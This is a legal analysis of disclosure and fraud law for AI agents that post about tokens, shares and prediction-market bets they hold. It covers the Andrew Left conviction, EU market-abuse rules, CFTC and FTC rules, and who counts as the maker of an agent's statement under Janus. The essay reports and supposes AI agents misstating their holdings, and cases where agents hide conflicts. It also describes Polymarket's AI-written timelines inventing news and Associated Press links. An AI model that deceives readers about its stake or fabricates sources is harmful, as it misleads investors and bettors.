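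Courts have also applied the idea of scalping to people who are not advisers. In *Zweig v. Hearst* (1979), a Los Angeles financial columnist bought shares in a small company at a discount, praised the company in his column, and sold some of the shares as the price rose. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that he had a duty to tell his readers about his stake and his plan to sell. A year later, in *Chiarella*, the Supreme Court took a narrower view of the duty to disclose, so it is debatable how much of *Zweig* still applies.

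### Brokers and their analysts

Brokers have the broadest duties to disclose their stakes. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees US brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision, imposes these duties in two rules. One of them, Rule 2210, covers communications with the public. A firm that recommends a security to retail customers must disclose any financial interest that it, or an employee closely involved in preparing the communication, has in that security, unless the interest is nominal. The firm must also describe the interest, for example as a long or short position.

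Rule 2241 covers research reports on shares. The report must disclose a financial interest held by the analyst or a member of the analyst's household, and the firm must disclose when it owns 1% or more of a class of the company's shares. The firm must also generally stop analysts from trading against their latest recommendation, such as by selling an hour after telling the public to buy, even with a disclosure.

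A brokerage that ran its own posting agent would have to meet these standards. A customer who connects an agent to a Robinhood account does not become a broker by doing so, and the two rules don't govern what that agent posts. Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argues more broadly that US regulation sorts firms into categories that assume people do the regulated work under human supervision, and he wants Congress to act promptly, according to the firm's summary, *Agentic AI and securities law*. He is right about the rules for brokers and advisers, which depend on what sort of firm is speaking. His argument applies less to Rule 10b-5, which covers everyone and which prosecutors recently used against a man who talked about his own trades.

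### The prosecution of Andrew Left

Andrew Left ran Citron Research, which published reports and Twitter posts arguing that the market had mispriced a company's shares. He often held a short position, which gains when the price falls, and at other times a long one, which gains when it rises. The Justice Department's *First Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleged that he repeatedly built a position, published an extreme price target, and closed most or all of the position within hours or minutes. In December 2020, for example, he posted that he was long the vehicle company XL Fleet with a target of $60. The shares were trading at about $25, and four minutes earlier he had placed an order to sell at $27.50.

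His statements about his positions are the part of the case most like an AI agent describing its wallet. The clearest alleged lie came on 30 August 2018, after he had published a report attacking the Canadian cannabis company Cronos. By the end of trading he had closed more than 60% of his short position. That evening a CNBC host asked whether he was still as short as he had been that morning, and he replied that he had covered only a "small size".

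Some of Left's other statements were true or nearly true. On 8 January 2019 he shorted the streaming company Roku, posted that it was "uninvestable", and had closed the position by about 11:03 a.m. Around 1:20 p.m. he deleted the post and wrote that Citron was "watching ROKU from the side". He apparently held no position by then, but prosecutors called the statement false and misleading because he had made at least $700,000 on Roku that morning. An AI agent that sells its whole holding and then posts "I hold none" would be in the same position. In May 2019 Left told CNBC, "Yes I shorted some today", about Beyond Meat, a few minutes after closing about 98% of his short. This was accurate, but viewers would have thought he was still short.

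On 31 July 2019 Left's firm, Citron, also wrote that its fund would stay long the genetic testing company Invitae until the shares reached at least $65. They were trading below $30, and the fund sold 130,000 shares the same day. In a report on General Electric that August, Citron denied ever taking money from a third party to publish research. The Justice Department alleged that two hedge funds had paid Left more than $1 million each, one of them through false invoices. Section 17(b) would probably not have required him to disclose payments from hedge funds, but denying them exposed him to a fraud charge.

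Prosecutors first charged Left on 25 July 2024, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Andrew Left*. He went to trial in May 2026 on 17 counts: one of running a securities fraud scheme, which carries up to 25 years in prison, and 16 under Rule 10b-5. A charge of lying to a federal investigator about the hedge fund payments was dropped just before the trial.

According to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026), Left testified that he believed everything he had written about the companies and that no law sets how long a trader must hold a position after commenting on it. Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) describes broader arguments his lawyers had already made. They said that his reports contained no false statements, and that punishing him for not revealing his trading plans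 amounted to compelled speech under the First Amendment. They also said that nobody had lost property, because readers who bought or sold shares got the shares or the money they bargained for. The trial court rejected all of these arguments.

Left was right that there is no minimum holding period, but prosecutors did not need one. They argued that by announcing a position or a target he had told his readers part of the truth, and had to add that he was about to trade the other way. They relied on *SEC v. Gallagher* (2023), in which a federal court in New York held that a commentator who publicly recommends shares takes on a "duty to tell the whole truth", as Fenwick quotes it. If only a statement about one's position triggers that duty, an agent can still recommend shares without mentioning its account. If any recommendation triggers it, an agent that plans to sell can no longer safely stay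 silent, and much of the protection that *Macquarie* seems to offer disappears.

The jury convicted Left on 1 June 2026 of the scheme and of 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him on four counts tied to trades in four companies. In *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California said he made at least $21 million in profits and cited the "small size" remark as part of the scheme. The verdict does not establish that every statement in the indictment was a crime. Anders, Flodr and Holt (2026), in *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller*, conclude more narrowly that the government may treat misstatements about one's own trading, incentives and independence as securities fraud.

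Left's best remaining argument is probably that his disclaimer warned readers that Citron might trade at any time. Prosecutors replied that he knew he *would* trade and should have said so, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. The Ninth Circuit, which would hear his appeal, has accepted similar reasoning about companies. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), it held that describing a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if the risk has already materialized. A trader can change his mind, so his plan is less certain than a past event, but a sell order already placed with his broker is good evidence that he still intends to trade.

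Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, objects to the judge's jury instruction on half-truths. Institutional Investor gives two accounts of that instruction. In its own paraphrase, the judge noted that Left had told half-truths by not revealing that he planned to cover. Block says she told jurors to consider whether Left should have disclosed the plan. Block's version is more plausible, because judges normally leave such findings to the jury, and an instruction that decided the point against Left would be a much stronger ground for appeal.

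Block argues that the instruction wrongly borrows from *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court case about opinions in companies' registration statements, and that Citron owes no fiduciary duty to people who read its posts. He is right about *Omnicare*'s subject. But the half-truth rule is in the text of Rule 10b-5(b), which covers any person, and a fiduciary duty matters mainly when someone has said nothing. It is more debatable whether "Citron is long" implies anything about Citron's future trades. A trader can honestly think that a share is worth $165 and still take a profit at $150. People who read short sellers professionally presumably know that they do this, though Left's audience included many amateurs. The Invitae statement is less open to this defence, because it gave the price at which the fund would sell.

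The conviction is not final. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that the jury filled in an outdated verdict form and also found Left guilty of lying to an investigator, a charge that had been dropped. His lawyer asked for a mistrial, and the judge said she would rule later. As of late August, sentencing was due on August 31 and Left planned to appeal. Federal appeals usually take more than a year, so an appellate ruling is unlikely before 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Case Maps New Fraud Frontier* (2026) reports that another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, sided with prosecutors in October 2025 when it revived charges against traders accused of making misleading social media statements about their own trading.

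Short sellers have begun to disclose more about their trading plans without waiting for the appeal. Muddy Waters used to state that it intended to cover "a substantial majority" of its short positions after publishing, and now adds "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital told readers to assume that it had shorted "lots and lots" of shares just before publication and would buy lots back just afterwards. These disclaimers suggest that at least some firms would rather disclose more and keep publishing, although Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict would scare short sellers into silence.

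An operator could easily add such a disclaimer to every post, but it would have to match what the agent is programmed to do. If the agent is programmed to sell an hour after each recommendation, "this agent may trade at any time" has the same defect that prosecutors found in Left's warning. An agent's plan to sell may also be easier to prove than a person's, since it can be recorded in a dated configuration file.

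### The European rule

EU law would have made the case against Left simpler. Under Article 12(2)(d) of the Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in 2016, a person commits market manipulation by taking a position in a financial instrument, voicing an opinion about it in traditional or electronic media, and profiting from the effect on the price without simultaneously disclosing the conflict of interest "in a proper and effective way". A prosecutor does not have to prove that the person made a false or misleading statement. Left told readers about many of his positions, so the argument in Europe would have been over whether "may trade" was a proper and effective disclosure. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

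Article 20 also requires anyone who produces or spreads investment recommendations to take reasonable care to present them objectively and to disclose their interests, whether or not they profit. For people outside the finance industry, the duty applies when they directly propose an investment decision, such as "buy this share now". The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reminded social media users of this duty in 2021.

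Delegated Regulation 2016/958 requires everyone who makes recommendations to disclose any relationship or circumstance that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Professionals must also disclose a net position above 0.5% of the company's issued share capital and state whether it is long or short. The same duty applies to "experts", who include people who repeatedly propose investment decisions and whom readers would reasonably believe to have financial expertise. The operator of an agent that presents itself as a skilled trader could fall into this group.

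Small accounts will rarely reach the 0.5% threshold, which is €10 million for a company worth €2 billion and €20,000 even for one worth €4 million. A holding below the threshold is not automatically exempt, because the general duty has no threshold. An agent with its whole €15,000 account in one company's shares has an obvious reason to praise that company, even if it owns only a tiny fraction of the shares.

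The table below covers a hypothetical case in which an agent posts a recommendation of a company's shares while its account holds a large number of them, and the law treats the post as the operator's own statement.

| Rule | "I hold none" (false) | "I hold some" (true) | Nothing about the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5(b) | Fraud, if material and made with scienter | Possible half-truth if it hides a plan to sell at once or makes a large stake sound small | Usually lawful; under a broad reading of *Gallagher*, a half-truth if the agent is about to sell |
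| Section 17(b) | Violation only if an issuer, underwriter or dealer paid for the post and the post omits the payment | Same | Same |
| Scalping under the Advisers Act (advisers only) | Violation if the agent sells into the rise | Violation if it sells into the rise without having revealed that practice | Violation if the agent sells into the rise |
| FINRA rules 2210 and 2241 (brokers only) | Breach | Breach unless the post describes the nature of the stake | Breach |
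| EU article 12(2)(d) | Manipulation if the operator profits from the post's effect on the price | Manipulation if the operator profits and "some" is too vague to be proper and effective disclosure | Manipulation if the operator profits from the post's effect on the price |
| EU article 20 and Regulation 2016/958 | Breach | Breach if "some" is too vague to show the conflict; professionals and experts above 0.5% must also say so and state long or short | Breach if the stake could reasonably be expected to impair objectivity |

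## Tokens and prediction markets, where disclosure rules are thinner

GOAT and most of the other assets that made posting agents famous are memecoins, which the SEC does not regard as securities. Rule 10b-5, section 17(b) and the rules for advisers and brokers therefore mostly do not cover what an agent like Truth Terminal posts about them. Bets on prediction markets usually fall outside securities law too. Other laws against deception apply to both memecoins and prediction markets, but in the United States only one set of rules comes close to requiring speakers to volunteer that they have a stake.

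### Why a memecoin is usually not a security

In its February 2025 *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance applied the *Howey* test, which comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case. Under that test, a deal is an investment contract, and so a security, if people put money into a common enterprise and reasonably expect to profit from the efforts of others. The staff thought memecoins fail the test both because nobody pools the buyers' money to build anything and because buyers hope to gain from speculation and market sentiment, as they might with a collectible.

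The staff added that a promoter who only hypes a coin on social media and gets it listed on exchanges is probably not making the kind of effort the test requires. An agent that only posts about a token therefore probably does not help make it a security, however much the posts move the price. The staff acknowledged that federal securities law consequently does not protect people who buy or hold memecoins.

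The statement had no legal force, and it excluded products labeled memecoins just to escape the law. The staff noted that other federal or state agencies could pursue fraud, but Latham & Watkins lawyers Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025), in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities*, considered it an open question who would oversee these coins.

In March 2026 the SEC's commissioners replaced the staff's view with their own in the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026). They sorted crypto assets into digital commodities, digital collectibles, digital tools, stablecoins and digital securities. They classed memecoins such as WIF as digital collectibles. Dogecoin, which also began as a joke, is a digital commodity because people use it to run a working network. Neither a digital collectible nor a digital commodity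 is a security in itself. This is the SEC's reading of *Howey*, and a court could read the case differently.

On the SEC's reading, a memecoin comes back under securities law when its issuer attracts buyers by promising managerial work that would make them a profit. The promises must reach buyers before or during the sale, and they count for more if they include milestones, funding and an explanation of how holders will gain. Promises on the issuer's official social media account count, but promises by unaffiliated holders do not unless the issuer authorised them or colluded in them.

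Truth Terminal did not issue GOAT, so on this reading even a detailed promise from its account to make holders rich would not have made GOAT an investment contract, unless GOAT's anonymous creator was behind the promise. Suppose an operator launches a token, and an agent posting from the token's official account promises to trade with the proceeds and buy tokens back by June. That sale is probably an investment contract, in which case Rule 10b-5 would apply to what the agent says about it. Agents sometimes invent things to fill a post, so one could make up a business plan and expose an operator who never intended to sell a security to the rule. Whether the invented promise would count as the issuer's own is a separate question.

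Trading fees have less effect on whether a token is a security. Some collectibles automatically pay their creator a share of every resale, and the SEC does not think this makes them securities, because their holders receive none of that money. The same reasoning presumably covers the Lobstar token, so the fees that Lobstar Wilde's wallet received would not bring the token under the securities laws.

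Two attempts to settle the matter more firmly are unfinished. One is Regulation Crypto Assets, a set of rules the SEC proposed in August 2026. An issuer could file a certificate stating that it had completed or permanently stopped the work it promised, and its token would then no longer count as part of an investment contract (Orrick, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026) notes that the SEC could challenge a certificate and that states could still prosecute fraud. If the rules become final, a token could move out of securities law while an agent was still posting about it.

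The other attempt is the Clarity Act, a bill that would split oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC the larger share. It failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026 (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). The vote was 49 to 50, and the bill was still awaiting further action in late October (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). Exchanges that sell the coins themselves, rather than futures on them, still have no complete federal regime (Smith, *CFTC, SEC Crypto Rules Advance as Spot Market Gap Persists*, 2026).

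### The CFTC's fraud rule

A memecoin that is not a security is probably a commodity. In the March release, the agencies said that any crypto asset that is not a security, except certain regulated stablecoins, could meet the legal definition of a commodity. The CFTC supervises futures exchanges closely, but it has little power over ordinary sales of a commodity except to pursue fraud and manipulation, mainly through Rule 180.1.

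FindLaw's *Prohibition on the employment, or attempted employment, of manipulative and deceptive devices* (2025) reproduces a CFTC rule that closely follows Rule 10b-5, including its ban on half-truths, but applies to commodity sales, futures and swaps (a type of derivative). The CFTC must show intent or recklessness. The rule also covers attempts, so the CFTC could act against a false post that deceived no one.

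Paragraph (b) adds that the rule does not require anyone to reveal nonpublic information that might affect the price, unless a statement would be misleading without it. An agent's holding is such information if readers don't know which wallet belongs to the agent. Much as under *Macquarie*, then, an agent may usually praise a memecoin without mentioning that it owns some, but it may not deny owning it.

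The CFTC has used the rule against false denials. John McAfee, a businessman and programmer, recommended a "Coin of the Day", later a "Coin of the Week", to his hundreds of thousands of Twitter followers. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2021) alleged that he had an associate buy each coin beforehand and sell it as followers pushed up the price. In early January 2018, for example, the associate spent about 74.5 bitcoin on 119.3 million dogecoin. McAfee recommended dogecoin on 8 January, and his team sold almost immediately for a net profit of about 49.5 bitcoin. The CFTC put the profits from the whole scheme at more than $2 million.

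His recommendation of dogecoin did not mention his holding. In an interview on 22 December he had said that whenever he called a coin great, "I promise you I don't own any of it". That promise arguably makes every later recommendation a half-truth rather than a pure omission. An operator can create the same problem with one line in an agent's profile, such as "I never hold what I post about". The line may be true when the operator writes it, but it becomes false when the agent first buys something it has recommended.

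The CFTC (2021) called its case against McAfee and his employee Jimmy Watson its first over a manipulative scheme involving digital assets. McAfee died, and the SEC dropped him from its parallel case. Watson settled with the CFTC in July 2022 (CFTC, *Federal Court Orders Texas Man to Pay Over $290,000*, 2022) and also had to give up about $316,000 plus interest in the SEC's case. The CFTC's complaint is good evidence of how the agency reads Rule 180.1, but the case is weaker authority than it looks because the settlement left the theory untested at trial.

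### Endorsements under consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and the ban applies whether a token is a security, a commodity or a collectible. The FTC explains in its Endorsement Guides how it applies the ban to promotion. The guides are not binding law, but they come closer than Rule 180.1 to requiring speakers to disclose a stake without being asked.

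The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2025) requires an endorser to clearly disclose a connection with a product's seller if it might materially affect how much weight the audience gives the endorsement and the audience would not reasonably expect it. Business, family and personal relationships can all qualify, so the rule is broader than section 17(b), which covers only payment. A connection counts as unexpected if a "significant minority of the audience" doesn't know of it, according to InfoLawGroup's *FTC Releases Updated Endorsement Guides*.

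Lobstar Wilde's case seems to fit, because the Lobstar token's creators gave it tokens and trading fees, which is a connection with the seller by most standards. Regular followers presumably knew about the gift and thought it funny, but somebody who saw a single repost probably didn't know about it. In its 2023 notice revising the *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*, the FTC wrote that online disclosures must be "unavoidable" to be effective. A line in the account's profile or a public wallet address that readers have to look up would probably not be enough.

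The guides fit less well when an agent buys a token on the open market, because it then has a strong interest in the price but no connection with any particular seller. The FTC might argue that an operator who plans to sell once the agent's posts raise demand is the seller, and that the posts are the operator's own advertising presented as an independent bot's opinion. That reading of the ban on deception is sensible but untested for memecoins.

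The guides also cover endorsers who do not exist. Since the 2023 revision, an endorser can be whatever "appear[s] to be an individual, group, or institution" (quoted in JD Supra's *Hey, how do we contract with a virtual influencer?*). Chambers' *Advertising and Marketing 2025* concludes that avatars and AI-generated personas must meet the same standards as people. The operator of an openly artificial account would have a fairly weak defence in arguing that nobody mistakes it for an individual, because the operator is a person and the Act bans deceptive practices whatever tool that person uses.

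Creators of virtual influencers are liable for statements they know or should know are deceptive, according to InfoLawGroup's *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers*. That standard is easier to prove than the recklessness Rule 180.1 requires. The article's main example is a virtual character that claims to have used a product, which is bound to be false. But when an agent with a wallet says "I bought this token yesterday," the statement can be true of its account, and a reader who knows the address can check it.

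### Europe's rule on opinions about crypto

EU law does require disclosure from people who trade on the effect of their own opinions about tokens. The market abuse rules in the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) have applied since 30 December 2024. Article 91 extends a ban from the Market Abuse Regulation to crypto-assets, so people may not profit from an opinion they publish about a token without disclosing their conflict of interest at the same time. The ban covers anyone with even occasional access to the media, so people with small social media accounts are not exempt.

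Suppose an agent buys a memecoin, posts that it is the funniest coin of the year, and sells an hour later at a profit. Under Rule 180.1, the CFTC would have to find something misleading in the post or persuade a court that the whole plan was a fraudulent scheme. Under article 91, the missing disclosure is enough for a violation if the post moved the price and the law treats the post as the operator's.

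The European rule applies only to tokens that trade on a licensed EU platform or whose backers have applied for admission to one. It normally doesn't cover a newly launched coin on a site like Pump.fun, even though a single post moves new coins the most. The rule also requires a profit. Ayrey said he had made no trades after the hype around GOAT began, so he would have had a defense even if the rule had been in force in October 2024.

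Article 91 of MiCA separately bans spreading false or misleading information about a token's supply, demand or price when the person knew or ought to have known it was false. MiCA also covers conduct outside the EU, so an operator in New Zealand could break it. But it has no close counterpart to article 20 of the Market Abuse Regulation, which makes people who recommend shares disclose their interests even if they never profit.

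### Which prediction markets the CFTC covers

The CFTC treats contracts on the prediction markets it supervises as derivatives, so Rule 180.1 applies to lies told in connection with them. Rule 180.2 bans manipulating their prices. Supervised exchanges must also monitor trading and avoid listing contracts that are easy to manipulate. None of these rules requires bettors to disclose their bets when they post about an event.

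Regulation of prediction markets varies by exchange. According to Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem*, the CFTC regulates Kalshi, while Polymarket's busiest exchange operates outside US oversight.

| Market | What people bet | Does Rule 180.1 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Real money | Yes |
| Polymarket's US exchange | Real money | Yes |
| Polymarket's main exchange | Real money, in crypto | Only if the CFTC can show a sufficient connection with the United States |
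| Manifold | Play money | Probably not |

Techdirt's *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of more than 1,100 videos by paid Polymarket promoters. The Journal found that in 70% of them nobody had placed the bets shown, although the videos showed winnings of $1.9 million. The promoters filmed on an imitation of the site, did not disclose that Polymarket was paying them, and sent their videos to the company for review. By early June 2026, Polymarket was paying for the distribution of clips only if at least 60% of the audience was American, so the connection with the United States may not be hard to find.

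Techdirt's Mike Masnick argues that both the FTC and the CFTC could act on this if they wanted to. The FTC's case looks stronger because a hidden payment from a company to someone promoting its product is the standard example of a material connection, and the FTC would not need to settle where the exchange operates. The promoters were human, but a company could have an agent produce the same videos at much lower cost, and the duty to disclose would be the same.

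A trader on a prediction market can profit as much from a false report about the event as from a lie about their own position. Polymarket and Kalshi have both published such reports themselves. Axios describes a Polymarket post that attributed an invented quotation to Jeff Bezos, and a Kalshi post suggesting that the United States and Denmark were in technical talks about a US purchase of Greenland. Kalshi deleted its post, and its spokesperson said the company rarely gets things wrong when moving fast. The CFTC's supervision of Kalshi's trading did not stop the post, and critics cited by Axios make the same point about both companies' role as news sources.

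### Polymarket's AI-written timelines

Polymarket also publishes false reports beside its bets. Many of its market pages include a timeline called Market Context, in which AI-written entries describe news events and explain how each one moved the price. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University downloaded every timeline from markets with at least $1 million at stake, collecting more than 65,000 entries from 152 markets. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in August 2026 as *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information*.

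One entry falsely stated that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028 and linked to an Associated Press story that did not exist. An entry dated six weeks later reported a shortfall in her campaign's fundraising and a 40% fall in her price. In other entries, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, lost his re-election bid in July 2025 and won it that September. The Tow Center sent the AP 353 web addresses from the timelines, and the AP confirmed that none belonged to a real AP story. Almost a third of the markets with timelines contained at least one such link.

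Some entries repeated distortions from other sources. On 23 May a timeline cited the Financial Times as reporting that the United States and Iran had reached a deal. The Financial Times had reported that the two sides were "edging closer". The timeline's link led to Pravda Trump, a site in a pro-Russian influence network, which had changed the story to say a deal had been reached. Anyone betting on the date of a deal would have wanted to act on that entry immediately.

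The study doesn't establish how often the timelines are wrong. The 353 addresses amount to about half a percent of the entries, but the Tow Center used this test only on links labelled AP, and the errors were concentrated in election markets. The true rate is presumably higher than half a percent, and could be far higher in some markets. The study also didn't measure whether anyone lost money. The price movements in the timelines were real, but the software may have generated a false explanation for each one after the trades had happened. Those entries could still mislead later readers.

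The timelines are a feature of the site and hold no bets, so they have no position to conceal. They are still the clearest case of AI-written falsehoods published at scale beside real wagers, and Polymarket has prepared its defence. It labels the timeline experimental and "not trading advice" in a small notice. It disclaims any duty to verify information shown on the trading system in the rulebook it filed with the CFTC for its US exchange. Customers also agree, under the website's terms of use, that they do not rely on anything they read on the site.

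David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks such terms may make it harder for individual customers to sue. Courts have generally enforced them, and a person who has agreed not to rely on a statement will struggle to argue that it deceived them. Hoffman sees two kinds of plaintiff who could sue because they never agreed to the terms. A newspaper like the Financial Times could sue over damage to its reputation, whether or not Polymarket owes its customers anything. A state attorney general could bring a case for deceptive trade practices, because a clause in a consumer contract does not bind the state.

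Hoffman's reasoning should also apply to the CFTC, at least on the US exchange, because a company cannot exempt itself from Rule 180.1 through a clause in its own rulebook. Recklessness would be the harder element to prove. Before August 2026, Polymarket could perhaps have said that it had not noticed the false entries. It has now received a detailed list of questions from the Tow Center, which it did not answer, so leaving the same entries online would look considerably worse. But neither of Hoffman's plaintiffs would be suing mainly to repay bettors. A newspaper would recover for its own injury, and whether an attorney general obtained refunds would depend on state law and how the case ended.

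### Position statements on Manifold

Manifold is the least legally supervised of these markets and in some ways has the best disclosure. It marks bot accounts with a robot symbol and can show a trade beside the related comment, for example "bought Ṁ10 YES" (Ṁ is mana, the site's play money). Agents there often state their positions in words too.

In early 2026, Terminator2 created the market *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio*, on whether any AI agent would demonstrate a return of more than 10% by the end of the year. The description identifies Terminator2 as an AI agent running such a portfolio, with 12 positions on Manifold and therefore "skin in the game". In a comment, Terminator2 first identified itself as the market's creator, then wrote that it was betting YES, gave its reasons, and promised to be open about its profits and losses. A purchase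 of Ṁ10 appears with the comment.

This is more than US law would require of a person posting about a memecoin. The disclosure also reveals a conflict of interest that it cannot remove, because Terminator2 decides whether the market resolves YES and has bet that it will. Some evidence suggests that it has not abused this power. According to a summary that Manifold's software generated on 11 February, the creator had clarified that an agent would have to show a return on the money it invested, separate from loans and bonuses, and prove that it made its own decisions. Those conditions make YES harder to reach, which works against Terminator2's bet.

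Manifold pays creators a bonus for each new bettor, so Terminator2 gains from attracting people to the market whichever way they bet. The description does not mention this bonus. Experienced users know about it, but newcomers may not. One of the robot-marked comments is a reply to "@marbinner" that jokingly pleads guilty to "cross-platform shilling" of the market on Moltbook. The market's page does not mention that marbinner built Terminator2, so a reader could easily take the exchange for banter between an agent and a stranger.

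Manifold's market *Will a clawdbot have been proven to have exfiltrated without help* is about whether anyone would prove, by the end of February 2026, that an OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) agent had sent data to another machine without human help. CalibratedGhosts, the account of the three Opus agents, identified itself in a comment and wrote, "We are long YES here". It gave its reasons and conceded that the 67% price reflected real uncertainty about the standard of proof. This is a good disclosure by the standards of the Left prosecution because it states the direction of the bet alongside the argument for it, though it omits the size.

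Other robot-marked comments on the same market are unsigned and more specific. One reports adding Ṁ25 for a total of Ṁ75, and another reports a holding of Ṁ50. Every stated position is YES, and most of the comments that state one argue that the price is too low. They may come from several agents or from one account adding to its bet. Four agents reaching the same conclusion separately would be better evidence than one agent posting four times. Readers can check this on the live site, which shows the account behind each comment and each account's trades, but they can't check it from comments copied elsewhere.

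An agent called Marvin signed two comments on the market without mentioning any bet. In one it described itself as "an actual clawdbot" with no interest in exfiltrating data, and said that its value depended on trust. Marvin had an obvious reason to play down the danger, which was to protect its reputation. A list of its trades would not have revealed that reason, but Marvin had said it was a clawdbot, so readers could allow for the bias.

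Manifold's records show what an account holds and when it traded, but not whether the operator bets from a second account, whether somebody outside the site paid for a comment, or whether the agent chose its bets as independently as it claims. Manifold can publish this much because it stores bets and comments in the same database under the same name. An agent that posts on X and trades from a crypto wallet leaves records in two places, and readers can compare them only if someone has truthfully linked the wallet to the account.

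## Who counts as the maker of an agent's statement

Someone suing over an agent's false post about its wallet must also show whose statement it was. Part (b) of Rule 10b-5 applies only to a person who "makes" an untrue statement, and in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) the Supreme Court read that verb narrowly. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 uses the same verb, so *Janus* probably matters for commodities too, although the cases below concern securities.

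### Janus and the speechwriter

Janus Capital Group, a listed company, created a family of mutual funds. Its subsidiary, Janus Capital Management, ran the funds' investments and administration. The funds belonged to a separate trust owned entirely by its investors. The trust's prospectuses suggested that the funds would discourage market timing, rapid trading that exploits delays in updating a fund's price, at other investors' expense. In September 2003 New York's attorney general alleged that the group had secretly allowed market timing. Investors pulled money out of the funds, and the listed company's shares fell from $17.68 to $13.50 in just over three weeks. Its shareholders sued, arguing that the management company had helped write the prospectuses and had therefore made the false statements in them.

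The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the trust had made the statements. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the maker is whoever has "ultimate authority over the statement", which means the final say over its content and whether and how to communicate it. Justice Thomas compared the management company to a speechwriter, who may draft every word but doesn't control what the speaker says. Every officer of the trust was also an officer of the management company, but the trust had its own board and filed the prospectuses in its own name. Thomas added that attributing a statement to someone is ordinarily strong evidence that they made it.

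Justice Breyer, dissenting, argued that in ordinary English several people can make one statement. He also worried about managers who write a false prospectus and fool the board into issuing it. The managers would not be makers and the board would not have known the prospectus was false, so nobody would have violated part (b). Donald Langevoort, a Georgetown law professor, named this problem in the title of *Lies Without Liars?* An AI agent could create a similar gap, because it can produce a false statement but is not a person who can be liable for it.

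### An operator who reads nothing

Suppose an operator gives an agent an X account and a brokerage account and tells it to post about its trades. She doesn't read the posts before they go out, but she can delete them and switch the agent off. The agent posts that it holds no shares in a company when it holds thousands.

The argument for treating her as the maker is that *Janus* requires only that a person have authority over a statement, whether or not they use it. She opened the account, wrote the instructions and decided that posts would go out unread, which is itself a decision about how to communicate. Nobody else has a better claim to be the maker. In *Janus* the Court was choosing between two legal persons, one of which had the final say over the other's drafting, whereas here the only other candidate is software. Langevoort notes that the management company's lawyers at the Supreme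 Court compared one kind of indirect violation to a ventriloquist speaking through a dummy, and when the dummy is not a legal person, the ventriloquist is clearly the speaker.

But the agent chooses its own words. Authority over content arguably means the power to decide it before publication, and the operator gave that up. She can delete the post later, but that doesn't help readers who have already traded. If the power to delete made her the maker, X would be a maker too, since it can delete the post and suspend the account, and hardly anyone would say that X made the statement. If the account carries only the agent's name, the post isn't attributed to her either.

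The operator is probably the maker. X did not choose the account's purpose or decide to let a model write for it, and attributing a post to software does not identify another person who could be the maker instead. But the point is unsettled. The *Janus* test works best for formal filings, where the law makes someone responsible for the document, and Langevoort listed informal publicity among the questions *Janus* left open. Joe Hall of Davis Polk writes that securities law "depends on pinpointing who decided what, and why". In this example, nobody decided on this particular post, although the operator decided that there would be posts.

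Ayrey selected and filtered his model's output, so he would have a harder time denying authority over what Truth Terminal published. *Janus* therefore gives operators a bad incentive to review less, because each post they review is further evidence that they control what the agent publishes.

### Liability without being the maker

In October 2009, Francis Lorenzo, the director of investment banking at a Staten Island brokerage, emailed prospective investors about a client, Waste2Energy. The emails promised "3 layers of protection", including $10 million in "confirmed assets", although Lorenzo knew that the company had just reported total assets of $370,552. A federal appeals court held that Lorenzo was not the maker of the statements, even though he had signed the emails with his own name and title, because his boss had supplied and approved the text.

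The Supreme Court held Lorenzo liable anyway. In *Lorenzo v. SEC*, it ruled that a person who spreads false statements to investors with intent to defraud can violate parts (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5, which cover fraudulent schemes and practices (Chan Robles, *Lorenzo v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2019). The Court thought liability would typically be inappropriate for someone only tangentially involved, such as a mailroom clerk. The Congressional Research Service's *Lies and Schemes* (2019) points out that the Court did not explain why a clerk who knew about the fraud should escape liability. It is therefore unclear whether someone who merely keeps an agent's server running would be liable.

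*Lorenzo* helps against an operator who spreads a post she knows is false. It helps little against one who never reads the posts, because scheme liability still requires scienter. But an operator who set up the agent to attract buyers with false claims so that she could sell to them could be liable for the scheme even if she never read the posts.

An operator can also adopt the agent's statement as her own. The Janus management company had put the trust's prospectuses on its website, and the Court held that hosting a document is not enough to adopt it. An operator who reposted the agent's claim and added "I run this bot and it's right" would plainly adopt it. Reposting without comment is a less clear case, though the SEC has used its advertising rules for advisers to penalise Wealthfront, a firm that manages portfolios mainly by software, over reposts.

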